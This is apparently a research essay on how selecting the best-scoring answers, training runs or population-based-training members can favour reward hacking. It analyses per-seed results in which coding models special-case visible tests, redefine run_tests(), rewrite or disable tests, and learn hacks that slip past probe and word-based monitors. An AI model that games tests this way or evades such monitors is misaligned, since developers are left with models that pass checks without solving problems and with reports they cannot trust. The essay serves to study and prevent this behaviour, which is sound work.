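Here Q is the distribution of the model's ordinary answers and P is the distribution of the selected ones. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and grows as selection makes some answers much more likely. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

For best-of-n selection, the divergence has a simple formula. An answer that scores higher than a share u of all answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of that factor over the selected answers is

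log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. As Wahi notes, it is an upper bound in general. It depends only on n, so it measures how strongly the developer has selected, not whether the selection did any good.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used this measure in 2022. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true objective. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score followed

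R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted a test with up to 60,000.

The normal model explains the first part of this curve. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly in proportion to the square root of log n, and so to d. With equal spreads, the winner's V is 1.09 at n = 10, where d is 1.18, and 1.77 at n = 100, where d is 1.90. Independent normal errors would therefore give nearly a straight line, with β close to zero. The paper attributes the downward bend mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the selected answers increasingly differ from those the proxy was trained on. β was smaller for larger proxies.

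Kwa and colleagues offer a related explanation. The scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. For example, one model's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a language model were close to normally distributed. Light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality wouldn't make true reward fall, so they think the errors in the 2022 experiments probably depended on true quality. They can't rule out that the reward models in those experiments had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they examined.

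Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as selection increases, true reward can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. In Wahi's simple example of steady improvement, the proxy overstates every answer's quality by the same amount, so it still ranks the answers correctly and more selection can only help.

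These four shapes are the only ones if average true reward turns at most once between the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true reward, but that is too general. The curve can turn as many times as average true reward does over that range. In the middle column of the table above, V rises, falls and rises again, and capping it at some extreme value to make it bounded wouldn't change that. If a score has several exploits of different quality, a developer who has seen true reward fall once can't assume that it will keep falling.

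How far selection can usefully go also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

M is the number of pairwise comparisons used to train the proxy, each recording which of two answers is better. K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the model's ordinary answers that the developer allows. The analysis assumes that true rewards are normally distributed. Under that assumption, even someone who knew every true reward couldn't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations within the budget. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and can't identify anything better than the best of those. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more selection brings little further gain and may do harm.

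Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any number of answers. A straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they support √log M less decisively, because log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The peaks also show how much a developer could gain by knowing when to stop adding answers, though in practice this would require access to the true reward.

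### From answers to training runs

The formulas for the highest of n draws also apply to runs, provided the runs are independent and use the same recipe. The KL formula applies too, with Q now the distribution of trained models that the recipe produces. With four runs, the distribution of the best-scoring model diverges from Q by at most 0.64 nats.

Developers can rarely afford as many training runs as researchers can sample answers. If a curve of the form d(α − βd) peaks at 1,000 draws, the best of 10 would achieve about 74% of the maximum gain, and the best of 100 about 95%. If training runs differed the way answers do, choosing the best-scoring of a handful would usually help.

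But each run may settle on a strategy and then use it everywhere, so runs can differ in a way that answers don't. The exploit described earlier appears in one of every 1,000 answers before training, but about 23% of runs find it at the first step. A sample of 10 answers from before training has only a 1% chance of including it. If all the runs that found it at the first step became exploit runs, a pool of 10 runs would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. Training can therefore make an error that is rare among answers common among runs, and selection among very few runs can then do harm.

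Training also changes every run before selection begins. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the same rise and fall when it used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n selection. If all the runs were trained on the score used to select them, and all went past the peak, those that went furthest would tend to have the highest scores and the lowest V. V and E would then be negatively related even without a distinct exploit. The best evidence on whole policies comes from Karwowski and colleagues, who found such falls in a minority of their small environments. However, they varied how strongly each policy was optimised, not how many policies they chose among.

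The experiments on answers also average over many prompts, with thousands of draws for each. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A developer usually chooses among runs only once, so the result may be far from the average. In the normal model with equal spreads, the best-scoring run has a below-average V with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 20% for four runs and 9% for ten.

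A run's score is usually an average over many problems, which removes much of the random error. If a model passes 70% of problems in the long run, its score on a 500-problem test has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A larger test reduces this error further, but not the error from an exploit that works on most problems. So as the test grows, lasting differences between runs make up more of the remaining E, and the relationship between E and V matters more.

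The runs may not come from the same distribution. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models searches over training settings or prompts as independent draws from one distribution, with only the best result reported. This is a reasonable approximation for runs that differ only in their seeds, but less so when the runs use different recipes or when developers adjust later runs based on earlier scores. Even when only the seeds differ, the normal model doesn't determine whether V and E are negatively related, since that depends on what the runs have learned.

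## What seed-by-seed experiments on coding models show

The formulas so far don't show what real runs learn. Most papers report averages over seeds, which hide differences between runs, but an appendix to *hacktrace* gives visible-test and hidden-test results for each of 20 runs of a small coding model.

### Ten runs with a penalty for hacking

The 20 runs are a side experiment in a paper mainly about a monitor that detects reward hacking while a model writes code. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, for 120 steps on 574 simple Python problems. Each prompt included one test. A program that passed this test earned a reward of 1, minus a tiny deduction for length, even if it failed the other tests, which the model couldn't see. Each trained model then attempted 60 other problems. A model's visible rate is the share of these problems on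 which it passed the test in the prompt, and its hidden rate is the share on which it passed every test.

In ten of the runs, nothing discouraged special-casing. In the other ten, the reward included a penalty of ten times the estimated probability that the program was a hack. To estimate this probability, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, filled in the answer "Yes", and used a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations). The probe scored hacks above honest programs about 98% of the time on examples held out from its training.

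The paper calls a run collapsed if its visible rate is under 5%, hacking if its hidden rate is more than 30 points below its visible rate, and otherwise "alive and honest". These are the ten penalised runs, ordered by visible rate.

| Seed | Visible rate | Hidden rate | Score gap | Label in *hacktrace* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 91.7% | 6.7% | 85.0 points | hacking |
| 5 | 68.3% | 35.0% | 33.3 points | hacking |
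| 0 | 55.0% | 38.3% | 16.7 points | alive and honest |
| 6 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 points | alive and honest |
| 9 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 25.0 points | alive and honest |
| 2 | 46.7% | 36.7% | 10.0 points | alive and honest |
| 3 | 46.7% | 38.3% | 8.3 points | alive and honest |
| 8 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 points | alive and honest |
| 1 | 41.7% | 23.3% | 18.3 points | alive and honest |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points | collapsed |

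Seed 7 looks much like run D in the invented example. It passes the visible test on 55 of the 60 problems but fully solves only four. The penalty outweighs the reward for a pass whenever the probe's estimate for a hack exceeds its estimate for an honest failure by more than 0.1, so seed 7 probably found a way of special-casing that barely raised the probe's estimate. Seed 6 solves the most problems, 27, but its visible pass rate only ties for third place.

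Seed 5 is a borderline case. It passes the visible test on 41 problems and every test on 21, and the difference of 20 is just above the hacking label's threshold of 18. Some of those 20 may be ordinary bugs that the visible test missed. Even if all of them were hacks, more than half of the visible passes would still be real solutions, so seed 5 isn't an exploit run if that means a run that relies mainly on an exploit.

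### Choosing the run with the highest visible rate

Suppose a developer had trained some of these ten runs and kept the one with the highest visible rate. *hacktrace* doesn't report such an experiment, but its per-seed figures are enough to calculate the result. The table below averages over every subset of the ten runs and splits ties equally.

| Runs compared | Winner's visible rate | Winner's hidden rate | Score gap | Winner has the hacking label |
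|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28.5% | 22 points | 20% |
| 2 | 62% | 30.5% | 32 points | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 28.0% | 40 points | 53% |
| 5 | 77% | 22.0% | 55 points | 78% |
| 10 | 92% | 6.7% | 85 points | 100% |

The hacking share and the score gap both rise with every increase in the number of runs. The hidden rate improves slightly when the developer compares two runs instead of taking one at random, returns to about where it started with three, and then falls. A second run helps because it often lets the developer avoid the collapsed run or a weak one. Larger pools are more likely to include seed 7, which outscores every other run.

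The developer would not have spotted the problem by checking the correlation between the visible and hidden rates, because it is positive across the ten runs, at 0.24. It is positive only because of the collapsed run, which scores zero on both. Without that run, the correlation is −0.62. A collapsed run has almost no chance of winning, so it is no help in predicting what selection will keep.

Ten runs is a very small sample, and the fall in the hidden rate depends on one of them, seed 7. Without it, the top run would be seed 5, and selection would have raised the hidden rate from an average of 31% across the remaining nine runs to 35%, while widening the gap from 15 points to 33. The hacking shares depend on whether seed 5 counts as an exploit run. If only seed 7 does, they are 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100%.

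The last row of the table describes only the ten runs that the researchers trained, and another ten might not include a run like seed 7. If each new run were equally likely to turn out like any of these ten, the best-scoring of ten new runs would have an average visible rate of 82% and an average hidden rate of 17%, and would have the hacking label 89% of the time. That is still clearly worse than a random run, but the loss is much smaller than in the last row. The true share of runs like seed 7 is also very uncertain. Observing one in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 45%.

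With 60 problems, a visible rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the order of the seeds in the middle of the table is largely chance. Seed 7's 23-point lead is too large to be explained by noise in the scores.

### When most runs hack anyway

Of the ten runs without a penalty, seven had visible rates between 90% and 100%, and each fully solved exactly one of the 60 problems. Two collapsed. *hacktrace* counts the tenth as alive and honest, but it passed only five visible tests and fully solved no problems, so the label means little more than that its gap was small.

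Selection can change little here because 70% of the runs already hack. Keeping the best-scoring of two runs would raise the hacking share to 93%, and keeping the best of three would raise it to 99%. The average hidden rate would also rise, from 1.2% to 1.7%, because the only runs that selection could reject had solved nothing. None of the ten runs would have given the developer a useful model. Penalising hacks during training raised the average hidden rate to 28.5%, far more than choosing among the unpenalised runs could.

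In some experiments, all the seeds behave alike. *Steering RL Training* describes a loophole in a set of LeetCode programming problems. The prompt names the function that will check the answer, run_tests(), and the model can replace that function by defining its own with the same name. Every run trained without a countermeasure was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave models write access to a test function on similar problems. In all five seeds for each of two models, the model first rewrote the tests, then went back to trying to solve the problems, and finally returned to rewriting the tests with a more effective method. A developer choosing among such runs would get a model that exploits the tests whichever run scored highest, unless training had stopped during the middle phase.

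Selection can also be useful when none of the runs relies on an exploit. In its main experiment, *hacktrace* trained the larger Qwen3-8B on harder competition problems and used a separate language model to judge whether each program that passed the visible tests was honest. Ten of the runs used a penalty based on the paper's own monitor, again with a weight of ten. After 120 steps, the judge found almost no cheating in these runs, but their rate of honest passes on new problems ranged from 0% to 40%. The runs differed greatly in how often they submitted no code, and one run never submitted any.

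Choosing by visible passes works well for this pool. The top run has an honest pass rate of 40%, against an average of 24%, and choosing the best of three runs would average 35%. An honest pass is a weaker measure than passing the hidden tests, since an honest program can still be wrong. But the comparison suggests that the visible score wasn't the problem in the smaller experiment. Selecting by it helps when runs differ mainly in competence or in whether they answer at all, and does harm when the pool contains a run like seed 7.

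### The step at which training stops

Stopping training earlier leaves fewer exploit runs to choose from, but how many fewer depends on how much the onset of hacking varies between runs. Onset is the first step at which at least half of a run's attempts are hacks. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, using 33 training recipes. Each recipe consists of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. Most of the runs had the run_tests() loophole, and 20 used the visible examples described earlier.

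The researchers trained ten runs on each of eight recipes, split each set of ten at random into two groups of five, and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by an average of 23.5%, and by 45% for one recipe that put the problems most prone to hacking last. A simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model had an average error of 11.3%, without using any training run of the larger model. It also ranked the recipes more accurately than five real runs did.

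If onset steps are roughly normally distributed, a typical difference of 23.5% between two medians of five runs implies a standard deviation of very roughly 40% of the median. If the median onset were at step 100, the standard deviation would then be 40 steps, and about 7% of runs would have started hacking by step 40, 16% by step 60 and 84% by step 140. If any run past its onset outranks every run before it, the best of ten would be a hacking run 50% of the time at step 40 and 82% of the time at step 60, even though the typical run wouldn't start hacking until step 100.

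In other settings, runs may start gaming the metric at more similar times. In *Steering RL Training*, they started between steps 80 and 100, so stopping at step 60 would probably have been safe. The assumption that a run scores best as soon as it starts gaming the metric is also too simple, especially on easy problems.

Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) for evidence that a hack's initial frequency helps predict its onset, though it did not fully predict onset in their own runs. Starting with the easiest problems led to earlier onset than many other orders did, possibly because the hard problems were then concentrated late in training, when few correct programs were left to compete with the hacks.

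Deng and colleagues used their simulator to pick four orders predicted to delay onset. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Changing the order can therefore lower the share of exploit runs at any given step and give models more time to learn legitimate solutions.

The same reasoning applies to a single run if a developer saves the model at intervals and keeps the version with the highest score. Once hacking raises the score, the developer will tend to keep a version saved after the hacking began, even if an earlier one solved more problems.

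### How training amplifies a rare hack

In *Steering RL Training*, the model tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers before training and about 93% afterwards. In 79% of its answers, the program also failed the real tests.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) investigated where such behaviour starts. The model must solve a number puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and it can change both. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they also know whether the model solved the original puzzle.

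Only two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning was applied to them directly. The resistant models were then fine-tuned, before reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. Only solutions that passed the tests had been kept, but about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever hacked at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, and the rate was above 96% in the final evaluation.

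The fine-tuning data influenced how the models cheated as well as how often. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on the cheating solutions, nearly always disabled the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack without any such examples instead changed the target number to one it could reach.

More cheating examples generally made hacking worse. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking took hold latest with 5%. In two of the models it also levelled off at a lower rate with 5%, but in the third it reached about 80% regardless of the share of hacks. When the researchers removed all the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed close to zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other countermeasure they tried.

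These experiments compare models and training data, not seeds, so they don't show how often choosing the best-scoring run would mean choosing one that hacks. They do show that a few hundred examples or fewer can determine what most runs from a given starting model learn. A test before reinforcement learning would find almost no hacking, and training more seeds might mostly produce more runs with the same hack.

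Choosing the best of n runs can multiply the share of exploit runs by at most n. With ten runs, a share of 0.1% could rise to at most 1%. In *Steering RL Training*, training made the hack about a thousand times more frequent within a single run.

### Can training reach the exploit?

Some critics of selection arguments in AI alignment object that these arguments leave out whether training can reach the favoured behaviour. Exploiting a bug in a game may score more points than any other strategy, but if it takes a long, exact sequence of moves that no run ever tries, training can't reinforce it. Predicting whether a model will learn a behaviour therefore requires knowing what the model tries, how often it tries it and how the updates change the model, as well as whether the score would reward the behaviour.

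In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical questions, with another language model judging the answers. They added a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. They suspect it never emerged in the other two because the rewarded features, blessings in one case and a certain format in the other, were too rare in those tasks for the model to come across them.

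The bonus was the same size in all eight settings, so its size can't explain why hacking began at such different times. Wang and colleagues measured how often the rewarded feature occurred in good answers compared with poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Hacking tended to start earlier where the feature was more common in good answers. A plausible explanation is that learning to answer well also made the feature more frequent in those settings, so the model received the bonus sooner. This isn't established, because there are only six onsets and they come from different tasks.

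Coding experiments also vary in how easily models find a hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. The prompt also mattered in *hacktrace*. When the model couldn't edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 22% of attempts if the prompt demanded success by any means and said that recognising the examples was acceptable, compared with 0.9% without these statements.

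A related objection is that choosing among a few runs applies very weak pressure. Picking one of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of information, which can make an outcome ten times as likely but can't build a complicated strategy. By comparison, a single run in *Steering RL Training* generated and graded 51,200 programs over its 200 steps. If an exploit takes many small improvements to develop, training has to produce them.

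Both objections work against the idea that selection creates exploits, but they are weaker once some finished runs already use one. The developer then doesn't need to know how training reached the exploit, because some runs have already reached it. Choosing among ten runs is also enough to decide between strategies that training has already developed. Seed 7 was one run in ten, and making a one-in-ten outcome certain takes about 3.3 bits of selection. Because the choice was between whole trained models, it determined whether the developer got a model that solved 45% of the problems or one that solved 7%.

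The effect of selection therefore depends on what share of runs use the exploit. If runs that use it always score highest, keeping the best of ten instead of a random run raises the chance of choosing one from 0.1% to 1%, from 23% to 92%, or from 70% to almost 100%. The increase is largest when about 23% of runs use the exploit. When hardly any do, usually none of the ten runs uses it, and when most do, a random run would probably use it anyway.

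The same safeguard against hacking can work in some training runs and fail in others. *Steering RL Training* tested several ways of penalising suspected hacks or leaving them out of the updates, usually with three runs each. Most runs ended with either no hacking or hacking in 40% to 60% of answers. The model still learned to hack in two of three runs when a language model screened out suspected hacks, and in one of three when a probe did the screening.

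*hacktrace* found something similar with a penalty based on the words in a program. Models learned to hack without writing the comments that gave them away. Hacks rose to 46% of passing programs later in training, but most of the remaining hacks came from a few seeds. A developer who used such a safeguard and then kept the run with the most passes could easily select a run where the safeguard had failed.

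## Copying the leaders' weights during training

In the cases discussed so far, the runs train separately and the developer chooses among them at the end. Population-based training (PBT) selects among runs throughout training, with weaker runs copying the weights of stronger ones and then continuing to learn. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) introduced the method largely as a way to adjust settings during training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. But copying a stronger model's weights also copies whatever that model has learned, including any exploit.

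### How the algorithm works

PBT starts with a population of models, called members, each with its own random weights and settings. Each member repeats five steps:

1. It trains for a while in the usual way.
2. It gets a selection score, such as its average reward in recent games or its accuracy on validation data.
3. If it hasn't trained long enough since its settings last changed, it goes back to training.
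4. Otherwise, it compares its score with the scores of other members. If it is doing badly enough, it takes over a stronger member's weights and settings.
5. A member that has just copied another changes the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and then goes back to training.

When training ends, PBT returns the member with the highest score. Jaderberg and colleagues call the copy step "exploit", but they don't mean gaming the score.

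"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" tests several rules for copying. Under truncation selection, each member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. Under t-test selection, each member compares its rewards from the last ten episodes (games or attempts at a task) with those of another member picked at random. It copies the other member if that member's average is higher and the difference is statistically significant under Welch's t-test.

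In the experiments with games and simulated mazes, the selection score was the average reward in the last ten training episodes, so selection favoured the same behaviour as training did. Compared with the same number of runs that had random settings and didn't copy one another, PBT raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the gain to chance, because agents "lucky in environment exploration are quickly propagated to more workers". This helps if the lucky agent has found the goal of a maze, but it also spreads the behaviour of an agent that has found a bug that gives free points.

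### How quickly an exploit can spread

Suppose a population of 40 uses truncation selection, and one member finds an exploit that always puts it at the top. Assume that all members reach the copy step at the same time, scores have no noise, copies keep the exploit, and no other member finds it independently. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

In each round, the bottom eight members each copy a random member of the top eight. At first, one of the top eight uses the exploit, so on average one of the eight copies comes from it. The exploit's lineage (the member that found it and all its descendants) keeps doubling until it fills the top eight places. From then on, all eight copies come from the lineage. If every round goes as expected, the lineage grows like this:

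1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40.

Copies of the exploit run fill the population in seven rounds, or about 7.7 on average after allowing for chance in the copying. The average is higher mostly because there is a 34% chance that none of the bottom eight picks the exploit run in the first round. In the Atari experiments, members trained for 250 million steps and could copy every 1 to 10 million steps, which allows 25 to 250 rounds. An exploit that appeared halfway through would usually have had time to take over.

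With t-test selection, the lineage grows nearly as fast under the same assumptions, to about 2, 4, 8, 14, 23, 33 and 39 members over seven rounds. But the t-test would considerably slow the spread of an exploit that works only some of the time, unless further training made it more reliable. The Q\*bert bug, which worked in eight of 30 games, would nearly always put a run first on a ten-game average. A run with the bug would pass a two-sided t-test at the 5% level against an ordinary run only if the bug worked in at least four of the ten games, which happens 26% of the time.

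Under truncation selection, only a member's rank matters, so an exploit that wins by one point spreads as fast as one that wins by a million. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analyse a version of PBT in which the size of the lead matters. If member i has selection score F_i, the probability that another member copies it is

exp(F_i) / Σ_j exp(F_j).

In a large population with fixed scores, an exploit that raised F by one unit would spread from 1/40 to 39/40 of the population after each member had copied about eight times. If it raised F by only 0.1 units, this would take about 73 copies per member.

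Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's average settings move towards those with the highest expected score if selection is strong enough and some further conditions hold. Their simplified model assumes that training is much faster than selection, so a model's behaviour soon depends only on its settings and not on its ancestors. This assumption fails for an exploit that persists once a model has learned it. Two models with the same settings can then behave differently, and the copied weights determine which behaviour spreads.

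### What happens to the honest runs

Copying doesn't necessarily make the top scorer more likely to be a run that uses an exploit. If each of 40 members has an independent 5% chance of finding an exploit that always gets the top score, at least one will find it 87% of the time, with or without copying, as long as copying doesn't affect the chance of finding it. Copying mainly changes the rest of the population. In best-of-n selection, an average of 38 of the 40 runs finish without the exploit, so a developer who discovers it can choose the best of those. In PBT, once the exploit has spread to every member, the developer has to return to an earlier saved version or start again.

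The table below applies truncation selection to the ten penalised runs in *hacktrace* to show how this might look with real scores. It holds each run's visible and hidden rates fixed. In each round, the two members with the lowest visible rates each copy one of the top two at random. PBT would also train the models between rounds, so the table shows only the effect of copying.

| Copy rounds | Members with the hacking label | Average hidden rate |
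|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 30.3% |
| 2 | 60% | 25.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 13.3% |

The first round removes the collapsed run, which makes it look like an improvement, but it also doubles the share of hacking runs. The fourth round eliminates seed 6, which solves the most problems. Best-of-ten selection would also have returned seed 7, but seed 6 would still have been available.

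A takeover also makes exploits look more common than they are. If all 40 members use the same exploit, one member may have found it and the others copied its weights, so a new run would not almost certainly find the exploit too. To estimate how often runs find the exploit, a developer would need to count independent discoveries.

A lineage that doesn't game the metric can die out even when no other lineage games it. Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of two populations, one playing an Atari game and one generating images, and found that all the final members of each descended from a single starting member. This alone doesn't show that the ancestor was especially good, because even if the scores were pure noise, a population of 40 under truncation selection would descend from one starting member after about 130 rounds on average. In both experiments, though, several large lineages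 survived for a long time before one took over.

As lineages disappear, the remaining members also try more similar things. This could make an exploit more or less likely. If the surviving lineage learned early on to avoid special-casing, all its descendants may avoid it too, but if that lineage is close to discovering an exploit, so are all its descendants.

### A bias towards early gains

PBT compares members by their current scores, not by how well they would do with more training. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, describe how PBT therefore tends to lower the learning rate too soon. Lowering it usually improves a model's accuracy immediately, but good schedules keep it high for much of training. On the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, PBT reached 70.9% test accuracy, compared with 76.0% for a hand-tuned schedule.

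PBT wasn't gaming the score in this case. Choosing short-term winners lowered the final model's validation accuracy, which was the selection score, as well as its test accuracy. Validation accuracy was 75.8% with PBT and 80.5% with the hand-tuned schedule. The gap between validation and test accuracy was similar, at 4.9 points for PBT and 4.5 for the hand-tuned schedule.

Dalibard and Jaderberg propose a variant called FIRE PBT, which divides the population into groups. One group selects on the current score as usual. The others favour members that improve quickly when trained further with the next group's settings. Separate workers, called evaluators, measure this by copying a member's weights and training them with those settings. If an evaluator's model does significantly better than the member whose settings it borrowed, that member copies the evaluator's weights. With 50 workers, FIRE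 PBT reached 76.1% test accuracy. FIRE PBT assumes that if two similar networks train with similar settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. But a model whose score is rising because it has just found an exploit would also look promising by this measure.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) instead varies how often members copy. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, with copying every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps, depending on the group. Weak members can also copy from other groups. They take both weights and settings from a slower group, but only weights from a faster one. This keeps settings that bring only short-term gains out of the slower groups.

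The table gives the best agent's reward on five simulated walking and running tasks, averaged over the middle half of seven repetitions. The runs without copying kept their initial random settings.

| Task | No copying, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | No copying, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
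| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT was ahead after 50 million steps but had barely improved further by 1 billion steps, while the best run without copying had more than doubled its reward. In one PBT experiment on Humanoid, where agents can get stuck on strategies such as running on one leg, the reward stopped improving after 340 million steps. Running on one leg still does the task, so it isn't clearly an exploit, but it shows how a mediocre strategy that agents learn quickly can displace ones that take longer to learn.

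An exploit that is quick to learn could do the same. In best-of-n selection, a large enough pool nearly always contains one of the few honest runs that can beat a fixed-score exploit. Under PBT, such a run would have to outscore the exploit before being overwritten with a copy of a run that uses it. If hard-coding the visible answers takes 50 training steps and learning to solve the problems takes 500, the honest runs may all be overwritten before they learn enough to win.

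The same bias can eliminate an exploit that raises the score only later in training. A member whose score has to fall before the exploit starts working may drop into the bottom 20% and copy another member's weights. In best-of-n selection, it would keep training and might win. PBT therefore favours exploits that raise the score early, and its overall effect on how often exploits win depends on whether early or late exploits are more common.

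Some versions of PBT preserve lineages for longer. *IMPALA* (2018) allowed no copying during the first 20 million frames of training, because very rapid early adaptation reduces diversity. After that, members copied only from those scoring more than 5 percentage points higher. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) periodically restarts the search and gives half the members new random weights, so those members start without any exploit the old population had learned.

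### When the selection score is closer to the goal

PBT can also correct for a poor training objective. The selection score doesn't have to be something that gradient updates can optimise directly, so a developer can train on a convenient measure and select on a better one.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate weight copying with two runs that each adjust two numbers. The true score is highest, at 1.2, when both numbers are zero, but each run's training objective pushes only one of them towards zero. Trained separately, the runs get stuck at a true score of about 0.4. They reach 1.2 if, every four steps, the weaker run copies the stronger one and slightly changes the direction of its updates. Copying can combine the runs' progress because the run to copy is chosen by its true score, not by either training objective.

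"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" describes using PBT to train 32 models to translate English into German, selecting on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. Compared with a carefully tuned baseline, PBT raised BLEU from 23.71 to 24.23 on the validation set and from 22.30 to 22.65 on a separate test set. About two thirds of the gain carried over to new sentences, which is good evidence that PBT didn't merely select for luck on the validation sentences. But the test also used BLEU, so a change that raised BLEU without improving the translations could have raised both scores.

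"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" separates selection from reporting more carefully in its experiment with 45 image generators. The usual measure, the Inception score, is high when an image classifier is confident about what each image shows and the images cover many categories. PBT selected on a version that used a classifier trained on CIFAR, a set of small images, and raised that score from 6.38 to 6.80. The paper also reports the standard version, which uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, and this rose from 6.45 to 6.89. PBT therefore didn't just exploit quirks of the CIFAR classifier. Still, both scores use the same formula, and an exploit that worked on both classifiers would have gone unnoticed. Human ratings of the images would have been a more independent check.

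### Copying weights or copying settings

PBT copies both weights and settings. A learned exploit is stored in the weights, so copying them passes it on directly, even without the settings. Copying only the settings can make an exploit more likely if they encourage it, but each member would still have to learn it.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared these options on four DeepMind Lab levels, using populations of 20. Without any copying, the best agents averaged 57.5% of human performance. Copying both weights and settings raised the average to 68.4% and improved results on every level. Copying only the weights gave 55.3%, with better results on two levels and worse results on the other two. Copying only the settings gave 43.4% and helped on just one level. The benefit on these levels came mainly from combining the two, but four levels are too few to show how much each usually contributes.

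Copying weights without changing settings is the purest form of selection among runs that differ by chance. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues, 2018) used this method with nine agents and a t-test at the 5% level. Doulazmi and colleagues tried it with 32 agents that all had the same fixed settings. Weight copying improved results on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but it could also do worse than training the same agents separately. Because the settings never changed, they attribute the worse results to lost diversity. Copying the current leaders can therefore eliminate runs that would have done better later, even when the runs differ only by chance.

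### The cartwheeling cheetah

The closest documented case of PBT spreading an exploit involves HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose reward depends on its forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used PBT and other methods to tune agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Some agents learned to cartwheel instead of run, and became so fast that numbers in the physics simulator overflowed and crashed it.

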